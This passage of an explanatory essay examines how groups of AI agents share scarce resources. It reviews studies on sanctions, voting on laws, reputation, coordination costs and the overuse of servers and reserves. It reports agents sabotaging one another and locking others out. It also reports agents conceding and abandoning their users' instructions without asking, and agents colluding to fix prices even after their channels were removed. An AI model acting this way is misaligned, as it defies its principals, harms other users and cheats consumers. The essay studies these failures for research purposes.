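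Talking takes little effort, but an agent that punishes others usually has to give something up. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied whether models would do so. Seven agents could each choose a group with or without sanctions. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and could put them into its group's pot, which grew by 60 percent before the group's members shared it equally. If all seven were in the same group, an agent got back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it contributed. Agents in the group with sanctions received 20 extra tokens, and could spend one to give another agent one token or to take three away.

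People in a similar experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward. All the models rewarded more often than they punished, and GPT-4o never punished. Llama-3.3-70B still contributed 18.7 tokens a round, slightly more than people did. The early reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4 and often explained that free-riding earned the most. Rewards at this exchange rate only move tokens from one agent to another, so a group that relies on them can do little against a determined free-rider. Because the agents received new labels every round and couldn't talk, they couldn't recognise repeat offenders or increase the penalty with each offence.

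In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse*, Rehm (2026) came closer to Ostrom's idea by letting agents make binding laws. After each harvest in a GovSim fishery, the five agents could propose laws written as short programs. The system tested each proposal on a copy of the fishery, the agents voted, and any law that won a majority applied from then on. When fish were plentiful, communities with laws avoided starvation in 30 of 40 runs, compared with 21 of 40 for communities without them. The difference is encouraging but could be chance, since it wasn't statistically significant after Rehm corrected for making six comparisons.

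In a harsher version, the lake shrank until it could sustain a catch of only 28, but the agents needed 35. With laws, one community in 40 avoided starvation. Agents often proposed expelling members to save the rest, but across all versions, such proposals passed only 1.6 percent of the time in test runs where a victim was named. Proposals to limit catches passed 35.4 percent of the time. When the community started with a reserve of 100 units, 11 in 40 avoided starvation, nearly all by sharing out the reserve. An overloaded AI service is an easier problem, because every owner can run fewer copies and nobody has to leave.

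The agents took procedure seriously. When Rehm told them that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which the proposed law provided, support for expelling another agent fell by 28 percentage points. It fell by only 10 points when they learned that the expelled agent would not survive. But their votes also depended heavily on the prompt. Under severe scarcity, 91 percent accepted their own expulsion after reading a sentence about duty to the community, compared with 2.5 percent after reading one about self-interest. A principal who writes the prompt can therefore largely determine how an agent votes.

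### A forum for agents

After an experiment in which agents flooded a shared job queue, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests a central forum where agents could agree on good practice and protocols. Agents there might agree that every tree halves its number of copies when a service starts refusing requests. Anthropic warns that success would depend on the agents' prompts and motives, and on how inclined the underlying model is to collaborate.

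In another of its experiments, the outcome depended heavily on the model. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. They soon began sabotaging each other's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of the 120 runs still ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended when one agent locked the others out or didn't end at all.

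In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the matter peacefully with a contest for the fastest program, but the losers gave up on their users' instructions without asking. A forum would need to limit what agents can concede on their own, or have principals approve the rules in advance.

A forum that every agent reads would also become crowded. If 1,000 agents each post 100 tokens and read everyone else's posts, together they read about 100 million tokens per round. Having one representative speak for each tree would avoid most of this reading, and is an example of Ostrom's layers.

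### Identity, reputation and a shared future

Ostrom suggests that some groups fail because their members can't communicate, have no way to build trust or don't expect to share a future. A forum addresses only the first of these problems. The earlier example shows why a shared future matters. One of four owners gains 22.5 by breaking the agreement to limit copies, but if the others then abandon the agreement for good, that owner loses 14.4 in every later round. Cheating brings no net gain if the owners expect at least 22.5/14.4, or about 1.6, more rounds.

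For m owners, the same calculation gives (m + 1)²/4m rounds.

| Owners | Further rounds they must expect | Minimum chance, after each round, of another |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 9 | 2.8 | 74% |
| 20 | 5.5 | 85% |
| 100 | 25.5 | 96% |

For cooperation to hold, members of larger groups must expect to share the resource for longer, because each member's share of the benefit is smaller while the gain from cheating stays large. The calculation also assumes that everyone notices a breach immediately. Ostrom criticises models that take such information for granted, since people in real commons put a lot of effort into watching each other. Agents may have an advantage here, because services already count requests and could show members the totals.

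The threat of losing future cooperation can't deter an agent tree that runs one job and shuts down, because it won't take part in any later rounds. But the company that launches a new tree every morning may expect thousands of rounds. The agreement therefore has to bind the principal and count each agent's breach on the principal's record.

Reputation also works better at the level of the principal than at that of the individual agent. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu et al., 2025) reports that a reputation system prevented cooperation from collapsing among simulated agents. Outside such simulations, Anthropic observes, agents start with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to", and a principal can copy or repurpose them at will. Because an agent that behaved well in the past may have new instructions, its principal's record is more informative,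 provided the principal can't shed it by opening another account. Even then, Ostrom doubts that reputation is enough, because communities where it mattered a great deal still paid for guards.

A farmer who breaks the rules has land and standing to lose. Principals could take on a similar risk by paying a deposit that they forfeit if caught breaking the rules. In the example, if other members detect half of all breaches, a deposit of 45 cancels the expected gain of 22.5 from cheating. A deposit also deters a principal who plans to use the service only once, which the threat of ending cooperation does not.

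Some agreements work even when the parties don't expect to keep dealing with each other. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that six recent models consistently acted selfishly in one-off games where everyone would gain from cooperation. Repeating the game helped, but much less when the partners kept changing. Binding contracts and mediators worked best. A mediator is a third party that acts for the players who choose to use it, following a plan they can all read beforehand.

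In one of the games, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both let it decide for them, but acts selfishly for the one who uses it if the other doesn't. If the other player uses the mediator, using it too yields 2 and staying out yields at most 1. If the other player stays out and acts selfishly, both choices yield 1. Selfish players therefore lose nothing by using the mediator.

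A shared scheduler could do the same for the four owners. It would launch 10 copies for each owner if all four sign up, but if any refuse, it would launch 16 for each owner who has signed up. If only one refuses, that owner faces 48 copies from the others and makes at most 25.6, compared with 40 for signing up. But the scheduler has to know who the owners are. The assistants that Willis and colleagues describe are anonymous and have no way to negotiate, so they couldn't set one up by themselves.

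### Agreements against outsiders

People who can agree to restrain themselves can also agree to exploit others. Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents bought the same goods at the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. In theory, sellers in this position undercut each other until the price is barely above what they paid. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still colluded by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

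Members of an agreement to limit copies face similar temptations. In the earlier example, admitting a fifth owner on equal terms would cut what each of the four makes from 40 to 32, so they have a reason to keep a newcomer out even when the newcomer's work is more valuable than theirs. Clear boundaries, Ostrom's first principle, give them a way to do so. Competing companies might also agree to produce less and charge more, and claim that they are holding back to relieve a crowded service.

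Given what happened in the pricing game, banning private conversations between agents would probably do little to stop this, and it could prevent useful agreements. It makes more sense to publish the rules, admit newcomers on the same terms as existing members and monitor prices. An outsider would have to enforce these conditions, since the members gain from ignoring them.

The owner of the resource may be an outsider too. Principals whose agents all read the same volunteer's website want it to stay online, so they have a reason to agree on a limit that prevents crashes. They have no such reason to keep down the volunteer's hosting bill. Unless the volunteer has a vote or can refuse their agents, the rules will protect the users from each other and leave the volunteer to pay for the traffic.

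## How often another copy is worth launching

All four answers assume that owners gain by launching more copies than is good for everyone. If the extra copies mostly waste the owners' money, a better default or a clear warning might solve much of the problem.

In the earlier example, each copy slowed the others by the same small amount. The example left out coordination, which matters a lot when copies work on one job because they have to combine their results and avoid undoing each other's work.

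### Gunther's law

Engineers who add processors to a computer face the same problem. According to *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020), Neil Gunther pointed out in 1993 that coordinating extra units in a large system can take more work than those units do. Gunther's formula gives the output of N units, here agents, as a multiple of what one produces:

C(N) = N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

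In *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, Gunther (2008) derives it from a queue of broken machines waiting for one repairman. Agents waiting for a lead agent to merge their work form a similar queue. Suppose N agents each work alone for 19 minutes, all finish at the same time, and then each need 1 minute of the lead agent's time.

- N, on top, is what the agents would produce if they never held each other up.
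- σ(N − 1) stands for contention, the time agents spend waiting for something that only one of them can use at once. Merging takes 1 minute out of every 20, so σ = 0.05. Without the last term, the formula would be Amdahl's law, under which output can never exceed 1/σ, or 20 times one agent's.
- κN(N − 1) stands for the work of keeping results consistent. It grows roughly with the square of N, because any agent's changes may clash with any other's. Suppose each merge takes 2.4 seconds (0.04 minutes) longer for every other agent in the group. Then κ = 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002.

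With 22 agents, each merge takes 1.84 minutes and the whole round takes 59.5 minutes. One agent working alone would finish about three pieces of work in that time, so 22 agents produce about 7.4 times as much. Output peaks at this number of agents, which is given by the formula N = √((1 − σ)/κ). With 80 agents, each merge takes over four minutes, a round takes nearly six hours, and output falls to about 4.5 times one agent's.

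An owner should stop launching copies well before total output peaks, because the last few copies add almost nothing and still cost money. Suppose one agent's output is worth 10 to the owner, and each copy costs the owner 2 and other people 3.

| Copies | Output (one agent = 1) | Owner's net gain | Loss to others | Net gain for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 33.8 | 18 | 15.8 |
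| 12 | 6.6 | 42.2 | 36 | 6.2 |
| 22 | 7.4 | 30.0 | 66 | −36.0 |
| 80 | 4.5 | −114.5 | 240 | −354.5 |

The owner does best with 12 copies, but everyone together does best with 6, the number the launch rule would allow. Anyone with the right figures could persuade an owner who runs 22 to cut back to 12. Going from 12 to 6 is different because it leaves the owner 8.4 worse off and other people 18 better off. An owner with a flat subscription has a reason to run 22.

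Real values of σ and κ are hard to find. In *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, a programmer puts them at 0.12 and 0.032 for their own work, which gives a peak at about five agents. Eight would produce slightly less than four. But the programmer chose the value of κ and didn't test eight agents, so these figures are only illustrative. There is better evidence for the general shape of the curve. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance rose with the number of agents up to a point and then declined, while token use grew with the square of that number.

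### Searching for flaws and building a game

In August 2026, Anthropic reported tests of large groups of agents on two very different kinds of work. In one test, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they all had the same prompt and shared a forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and genuine. For comparison, other agents searched assigned parts of the code independently.

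The coordinating agents, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. The independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw. Much of the difference arose because Anthropic had told the independent agents to search only the core directories of each project, while the coordinating agents could go wherever flaws were easiest to find. About half of the flaws they found were outside the core. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw within the core.

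So the experiment gives only weak evidence that coordination lets a search use fewer resources, but it suggests that large searches can be worthwhile. The 45 agents kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, and they missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found, so there was plenty left to find. But Anthropic didn't vary the number of agents, so we can't tell how much a 46th would have added.

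Agents writing one program depend on each other's work, unlike agents looking for flaws. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game in a shared code repository. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the agents merged a much smaller share of their proposed changes as the groups grew. In groups of 80, agents on these models proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

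Newer models merged most of their changes even in large groups. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did this by rarely editing each other's files, which lowers κ but gives up much of the benefit of working together. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes. Telling the agents to take fixed roles or follow a chief executive made little difference. Merged changes also weren't necessarily useful, and the games were bad whichever model built them.

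Any two open changes can conflict, so the number of conflicts tends to grow with the number of pairs. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) tested 747 pairs of changes that agents had proposed at the same time. The changes conflicted in 19.8 percent of pairs from the same kind of agent and in 41.7 percent of pairs from different kinds. If every pair had a 19.8 percent chance of conflict, ten open changes would produce about 9 conflicts and forty would produce about 154.

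### One agent against several at equal cost

A group of agents may beat one agent because it uses more computing. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies with this in mind. In 123 comparisons, a group beat one agent that answered once, and one agent that could answer several times was also tested. In 53 of these, the agent that could answer several times did at least as well as the group.

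One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, shows how this happens. On average, a single answer was right 67.0 percent of the time, and a debate among five agents raised that to 71.5 percent. A majority vote among five answers, without debate, reached 74.7 percent. This is evidence against having agents debate, but not against running copies, because the vote also needs five answers from the AI service.

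Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave both sides the same number of tokens for thinking. The questions required several facts in sequence. At all but the smallest budget, one agent generally matched or beat the groups. Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory. If C is everything one agent can read, Y is the right answer and M is a message written from C, then M can't carry more information about Y than C does:

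I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Splitting the work can therefore only lose information. The theorem assumes that one agent makes perfect use of everything it reads, but models often overlook things in long or cluttered material. Several agents that each have less to read may then do better. They can also help when each has evidence the others lack.

How much extra agents help depends heavily on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 combinations of model, task and form of organisation with matched computing budgets. On average, groups did 0.3 percent worse than one agent, but financial analysis improved by 80.8 percent under a lead agent, because separate agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. Planning in the game Minecraft got up to 70 percent worse. One agent could craft a wall in three steps: look up the recipe,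 move the stone and craft. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeds at more than about 45 percent of tasks. They tested only small groups, and their statistical model explains less than half of the variation in results, so the exact threshold may not apply elsewhere. But the pattern makes sense, because a capable agent leaves less for others to add, while coordination takes as much work as before.

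Newer models show something similar in programming. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had agents build whole programs and scored them with hidden tests. One set of runs used a single agent, and another let the agent launch up to 20 subagents at once. These are the results for 30 randomly chosen programs, with all costs at the same token prices:

| Model | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, with subagents | Cost, one agent | Cost, with subagents |
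|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

At equal cost, an agent working alone did as well as one with subagents, or better. More than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain came from a single program. The subagents also saved little time on these programs. On another set, they cut the average run from 27 minutes to 19 but cost 3.8 times as much.

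Subagents helped more on hard programs, but that advantage has shrunk from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Part of the reason is that older models stopped too early when they worked alone, while the newest model works longer without being told to. Adding one sentence that told GPT-5.6 Sol to examine the original program thoroughly before writing its own raised its score by 6.7 points and cost 50 percent more, whereas using subagents cost 275 percent more.

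In some exceptions, a group of agents does better than a single agent at equal cost. When Lyu and colleagues had agents keep working for many hours on three hard programs, subagents eventually did better at equal cost on two of them, but the lead was clear on only one. *SwarmBench* (2026) let one agent revise its work until it had spent as much as a group, and the group still did better on three of four tasks. That test used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so the result fits the idea that weaker models gain more from help.

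### Searches that a computer can score

Many copies make the most sense when a program can score every attempt and only the best one counts, as in the search for faster code or a mathematical proof. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested budgets of up to 100 agents on 12 such tasks in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026). They compared independent agents, teams of ten that shared a forum and, on four tasks, one large team.

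The large team did worse with 100 agents than with 64 on all four tasks, as Gunther's law predicts for a group past its peak. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent. They also beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. Using the same amount of computing to run one agent for longer helped little. On a task that involved classifying the points in a network, one agent averaged 52.0 after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12, while a team of two working for 6 hours gained 5.4 points.

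Independent attempts have no peak, because another attempt can't make the best one worse. The gain does shrink quickly. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the best of B attempts averages about μ + s√(2 ln B), so one more attempt adds roughly

s / (B√(2 ln B)).

By this formula, an extra attempt adds about 0.047 standard deviations when there are 10 attempts and 0.0033 when there are 100, but the hundredth agent uses as much computing as the tenth. Whether another agent is worth launching depends on the value of a slightly better result and the price of an agent. If the best number of agents for an owner is 100, halving the price of each raises that number to nearly 190. Cheaper models could therefore increase the load on shared services even if every owner chooses carefully.

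Attempts that resemble each other add even less. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) estimates that twenty independent runs of a web research task were worth only about 4.6, because they retrieved many of the same documents. The average overlap between two runs was 0.178. Substituting this for σ in Gunther's formula, with κ = 0, also gives 4.6 for twenty runs, and a maximum of 5.6 however many runs are launched. On the open web, website owners would still have to serve every repeated visit.

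Good organisation can delay this levelling off. In a two-hour search for faster code described in *SoL-Pi* (2026), one agent got a program down to 1,333 processor cycles for $39.20. A well-organised group reached 1,127 for $60.11, but another group spent $82.12 and reached only 1,366. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), which describes a physics search, suggests that even well-organised groups may stop benefiting from more agents fairly early. On one problem, the best score rose from 7.06 with 5 agents to 10.56 with 18, but only to 10.76 with 48. On another, 5 agents did slightly better than 48.

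### Where the conflict is real

Launching many copies usually hurts the owner too when the task is short, when its steps depend on each other, or when the parts of the program keep changing together. Owners are unlikely to learn from experience to launch fewer, because results vary too much. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, two runs of the same set-up on the same program differed by about 7 points on average, more than the typical gain from subagents. A company that builds agents can average results over thousands of jobs and set a better default, which could prevent much of the wasteful launching.

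The owner's interests conflict with those of other users when the work splits into parts that need little coordination, such as looking for flaws, trying many solutions that a program can score, or reading many separate sources. They also conflict when the owner mainly wants speed and will pay several times as much to finish sooner. In these cases the owner may be right to launch dozens of copies, and far more if the result is valuable enough. OpenAI's roughly 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem may well have been worth it to OpenAI. Appealing to the owner's own interest won't reduce such numbers, so other users need protection.

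Gunther's peak also applies to each job separately. An owner who shouldn't put more than five agents on one program can still run five on each of twenty unrelated programs, and the hundred agents will rarely interfere with each other except on the services they share. The time it takes to review the results may limit how many jobs the owner adds.

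## Whether agents hold back when a resource is scarce

When owners gain by launching dozens of copies of an agent, other users depend partly on the agents' own restraint. In 2026, several research teams tested whether groups of language models hold back when a resource runs short. Most groups of models either overused the resource or crowded into one part of it and left the rest idle. They did so for different reasons, which call for different remedies.

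- In a failure of motive, each agent gains by taking more, whatever the others do. Hardin's herdsmen are the standard example.
- In a failure of knowledge, agents would choose differently if they knew how much there was, how many others wanted it or how fast it recovered.
- In a failure of coordination, agents have the facts and would all prefer a better outcome, but can't settle who goes ahead and who waits.

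Checking whether an agent could have done better for itself, with the others' behavior unchanged, helps identify the problem. If not, the problem is motive. Otherwise, the agent either lacked information or couldn't predict what the others would do.

### When taking more always pays

Huang and colleagues set up a clear case of bad incentives. Five agents, which produce images, text, video, code and speech, share a server with 20 teraflops of computing power (one teraflop is a trillion calculations a second). In each round, every agent requests between 2 and 8 teraflops. If the requests total more than 20, the server multiplies each request by (20/total)². An agent's score is the quality of its own work, which rises with the computing power it receives.

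If all five ask for 4, they each get 4. If all five ask for 8, the total is 40, so the server cuts each request to a quarter and they each get 2. Asking for 8 is still the better choice for any single agent:

| One agent asks for | It gets, if the other four ask for 4 each | It gets, if the other four ask for 8 each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 2 |

The same holds for every request in the permitted range. Once the total passes 20, an agent that asks for x while the others ask for Y gets 400x/(x + Y)², which rises with x as long as x is smaller than Y. This condition is always met, because x can't exceed 8 and Y must therefore be more than 12.

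Huang and colleagues tried three versions of the agents' instructions, with five rounds and three repetitions each. One version put the agent's own quality first and avoiding cuts second, another reversed the order, and the third gave no order. After each round, the agents were told their allocations and the size of the cut. The agents overloaded the server under all three versions. The losses were smaller when the instructions put avoiding cuts first or gave no order, but some agents kept their requests high and counted on the others to reduce theirs.

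Agents told to put themselves first overloaded the server, which is unsurprising because the rules rewarded them for asking for more. It is more worrying that agents told to put the server first also overloaded it. Requests of 4 each would have met their main goal, so motive doesn't fully explain the overload. These agents may have failed to settle on equal shares, but three repetitions are too few to say much about why.

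### Selfish instructions and successful neighbours

An agent's motive comes largely from its principal. Willis and colleagues tested how much the principal's instructions matter, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote strategies in plain language and then turned them into code. Half the prompts asked for a collective attitude, with words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half asked for a selfish one. Each model wrote 512 strategies for each attitude in each game, for a total of 9,216 across all models. A strategy could take into account how many players had cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones.

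The strategies played three games of 20 rounds:

- In the common-pool game, described earlier, n players share a stock, and a greedy player takes twice as much as a restrained one.
- In the public-goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it. Contributions double, and all the players share them equally. A contributor therefore gets back 2/n of a unit, which is a half in a group of 4 and about 0.03 in a group of 64.
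- In the collective-risk game, everyone receives 2 units if at least half the players contribute. Players who don't contribute keep an extra unit either way.

The regrowth rule in the common-pool game helps explain why large groups have more trouble sustaining the stock. After each harvest, a nearly empty stock triples, a half-full one doubles and a full one doesn't grow. If one player in a group of four is greedy, three eighths of a full stock remains, and it regrows to 84 percent of the maximum. If one player in a group of 64 is greedy, the stock regrows to over 99 percent. The greedy player doubles its catch in both cases, but in the large group it does almost no damage and bears only a tiny share of that damage.

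Instructions changed how often the strategies showed restraint. Willis and colleagues ran the strategies against every possible sequence of moves in a short four-player game. In the common-pool version, collective strategies showed restraint 33 to 67 percent of the time, depending on the model, and selfish ones 12 to 28 percent. In groups of up to 256 made up entirely of collective strategies, those from Claude and GPT kept the stock productive, but Gemini's reached only half of the possible welfare in groups of 64.

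Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could each choose a model and an attitude. After several games, each user compared results with a randomly chosen peer and was more likely to copy the peer's choice if it had scored higher. The simulation ran for 2,000 generations, with 100 runs for each game and group size. In the table, 0 percent welfare is the worst total the game allows and 100 percent is the best.

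| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users with collective instructions, groups of 4 | Users with collective instructions, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |

In the common-pool game, the worst possible total is one full stock, taken in the first round, and the best is 10.5 full stocks over 20 rounds. Groups of 4 therefore harvested about 9.6 full stocks and groups of 64 about 2.4. In the collective-risk game, a group of 64 in which nobody contributed would score 24 percent, so the simulated groups did no better than if nobody had contributed.

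Small groups did better partly because of who happened to be grouped together. If half the users give collective instructions, an average of one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of such users. Those groups do well, and others copy their members. For a group of 64, the chance is about one in 18 quintillion, so selfish users in groups that large nearly always have someone to exploit.

This is a serious problem for restraint as a default, because even if a developer trained a considerate model, users who compared results might drift towards telling it to be selfish. This would probably happen less easily in practice than in the simulation, because the simulation leaves out the effort of switching and loyalty to a product, and real users rarely know how well other people's agents are doing. The exact figures depend on how strongly users favour successful peers, but the risk was higher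 in larger groups at every setting Willis and colleagues tried.

### When agents lack the facts

Agents can also waste a resource because their information is out of date. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and four rounds to finish it. Server B could handle two jobs a round. Server A was down for the first two rounds and could then handle six a round, but the status report was two rounds old, so it still listed A as down after it recovered.

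With basic instructions, agents running on GPT-6 Luna missed 61 percent of their deadlines. When Ezaki and colleagues added 69 words explaining that server A might start out unavailable and later recover, without saying when, the agents missed 7 percent. A reminder of similar length that repeated rules already in the instructions lowered the figure only to 52 percent. In a more controlled version with GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, agents without the explanation never tried the recovered server in 1,152 decisions.

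Those agents knew how many others there were. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), seven agents competed for a resource without knowing its capacity or how many of them there were, which is closer to the situation of an agent on the open Internet. But they are a poor guide to current agents because they ran on weak models, which had at most 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) and included GPT-2, from 2019.

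### Draining a reserve they would need later

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, the agents used up a shared energy reserve even though they had most of the relevant facts. Four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) each managed one household's electricity. Every household used 10 kilowatt-hours a night and produced 7.25 by day, so each was 2.75 short and the four together were 11 short in each round. The agents could draw on the reserve, which held up to 60 kilowatt-hours, started half full and regrew fastest at that level. They could also switch off some appliances or, if the reserve ran out, fall back on the public grid.

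The instructions told each agent to keep its own electricity running for as long as the simulation lasted. They also warned that heavy use of the reserve could reduce future capacity for the whole group. Agents were told the reserve's current level and expected inflow, but not how much the others were drawing, what level of use was sustainable or that the run would end after 24 rounds. They couldn't communicate with each other.

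The researchers varied how fast the reserve regrew and ran each model ten times at each speed. For each run, they measured the average amount by which the reserve fell below half full, the level at which it regrows fastest (adjusted for wear).

| Most the reserve could regrow in a round | Combined shortage in a round | Average shortfall below the best level |
|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 11 | 0% |
| 11 | 11 | 0–0.5% |
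| 10 | 11 | 13–36% |
| 9.17 | 11 | 39–58% |

The agents didn't drain the reserve when it could meet their needs, so they weren't just taking whatever was available. They began to overuse it as soon as their needs exceeded what could regrow. At the slowest regrowth rate, 29 of 30 runs effectively emptied the reserve, on average between rounds 14 and 20. The agents could have prevented this by saving only about 1.8 kilowatt-hours a night between them, which is less than half a kilowatt-hour each and under 5 percent of what a household used.

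Because of this overuse, the same agents ran short later and drew more than 90 percent of their backup grid power in the second half of the run. A faster-growing reserve didn't help when demand rose with it, and the average shortfall in that case was 63 to 72 percent.

Selfishness alone doesn't explain this result. The researchers calculated that self-interested households would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95 percent of the one before. At 90 percent, they would drain it about as badly as the language models did when it was scarce. The models therefore acted like impatient users, although their instructions were to keep the power on for as long as possible.

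*Draining the Energy Commons* calls this a coordination failure but accepts that poor planning or a weak grasp of how the reserve regrows could produce the same pattern. When Gemini reasoned for longer, its average shortfall fell from 46 to 10 percent, which suggests that such weaknesses were a large part of its problem. GPT and Grok didn't improve with longer reasoning. An agent can evidently have the facts in its prompt without working out what follows from them. This may also be why asking what would happen if everyone did the same helped some older models in GovSim.

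### When everyone picks the same server

Even well-informed agents can crowd each other out. In the last part of Ezaki and colleagues' study, nine agents each had one job and one round left. Server A could take six jobs and server B two, and every agent had proof that A was working again. Sending seven agents to A and two to B would have completed eight jobs.

The researchers tested five recent models with 24 groups each. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 each sent at least 212 of their 216 requests to server A. Server A completed six jobs, while server B, the smaller one, was idle in nearly every group. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, by contrast, sent too many requests to server B, about two thirds of its total, and its groups completed an average of only 4.9 jobs.

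Greed can't explain the crowding at A, because a purely selfish agent that expected the other eight to choose A would have chosen B. It would have been certain to succeed at B, but would have had only a two-in-three chance at A. Missing information doesn't seem to explain the crowding either. When Ezaki and colleagues told Luna and Haiku that nine agents were competing, Haiku still chose A every time, and Luna's choices didn't improve on average.

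Telling agents about recent traffic can even slow the group down. In a version where both servers worked from the start, Luna's agents received figures on the previous round's traffic. All 16 went to A, which turned away ten. Those ten all switched to B, and the eight who were left all went back to A. Without the traffic figures, agents mostly tried A again after a refusal, and the group finished sooner.

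A rule for dividing up the agents helped some models. Each agent received a random number between 0 and 1 and was told to choose B if the number was below 0.22 and A otherwise. Haiku and Sol followed the rule exactly and completed 7.5 jobs on average, slightly more than the 7.4 expected if each agent independently chose A with the best probability, about 74 percent. Luna was less reliable. When the rule covered only the low numbers and left the other agents free to choose, more than half of them also chose B, and completed jobs fell from 6.25 to 5.25. A complete rule didn't do significantly better. It would be safer for ordinary software to assign the servers.

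Luna and Haiku lost nothing by all choosing A when there was slack, either because six jobs were waiting instead of nine or because a second round remained.

### Four agents and two places

Mori and Johnson also told their agents the capacity and the number of players. They did 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, each with three or four agents. The agents couldn't communicate, but they saw attendance figures for the last five to ten rounds. When four agents shared two places, the larger models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds, and the smaller ones (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku) in 53.8 percent. Agents following the C/N rule would overload it in about 31 percent.

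This comparison is less fair to the models than it looks, because their goal wasn't to prevent overload. An agent scored +1 if it went ahead and there was room, or if it stayed away and the resource was overloaded. Otherwise it scored −1. So an agent lost a point when its staying away kept demand within capacity.

Under this scoring, selfish agents would overload the resource in about 57 percent of rounds. Suppose each of the other three agents goes ahead with probability p. An agent that goes ahead scores if at most one of the others does too, which has probability (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)², while one that stays away scores only if all three others go ahead, which has probability p³. These probabilities are equal when p is about 0.65. If all four agents go ahead with that probability, the chance that three or more do so in the same round is about 57 percent.

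The smaller models thus did roughly as well as selfish agents that chose sensibly at random. The scoring alone could explain why they overloaded the resource more often than agents following the C/N rule, which would make this a failure of motive. The larger models overloaded the resource about 16 percentage points more often than the selfish agents. Mori and Johnson suggest that capable models find the same patterns in the attendance figures and act on them together, which would be a failure of coordination.

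The gap between large and small models may not be reliable evidence. The two sets of runs may also have differed in the personalities the prompts gave the agents and in how much randomness the researchers added. The 72.5 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with another of their results. Each overload involves at least three of the four agents, so the average agent must have taken part in an overload in at least 54 percent of rounds. Yet Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from their large-model runs with four players in a category that averaged 21 percent.

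The effect of the prompts was much larger. With three agents and one place, a sentence or two about the agent's personality produced these results with the larger models:

| Personality of all three agents | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Cautious, prefers to avoid crowds | 25% |
| Likes to do the opposite of others | 70% |
| Believes that patterns repeat | 81% |
| Optimistic that there will be room | 89% |

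The C/N rule gives 26 percent here, while selfish agents choosing at random would produce 50 percent. A developer could therefore get a great deal of restraint from a short instruction. But restraint disadvantages the agents that show it, which would give their principals good reason to remove the instruction. Across all the runs, agents in the most cautious category went ahead in only a fifth of rounds, and their longest spell without a place averaged 74 rounds.

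### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

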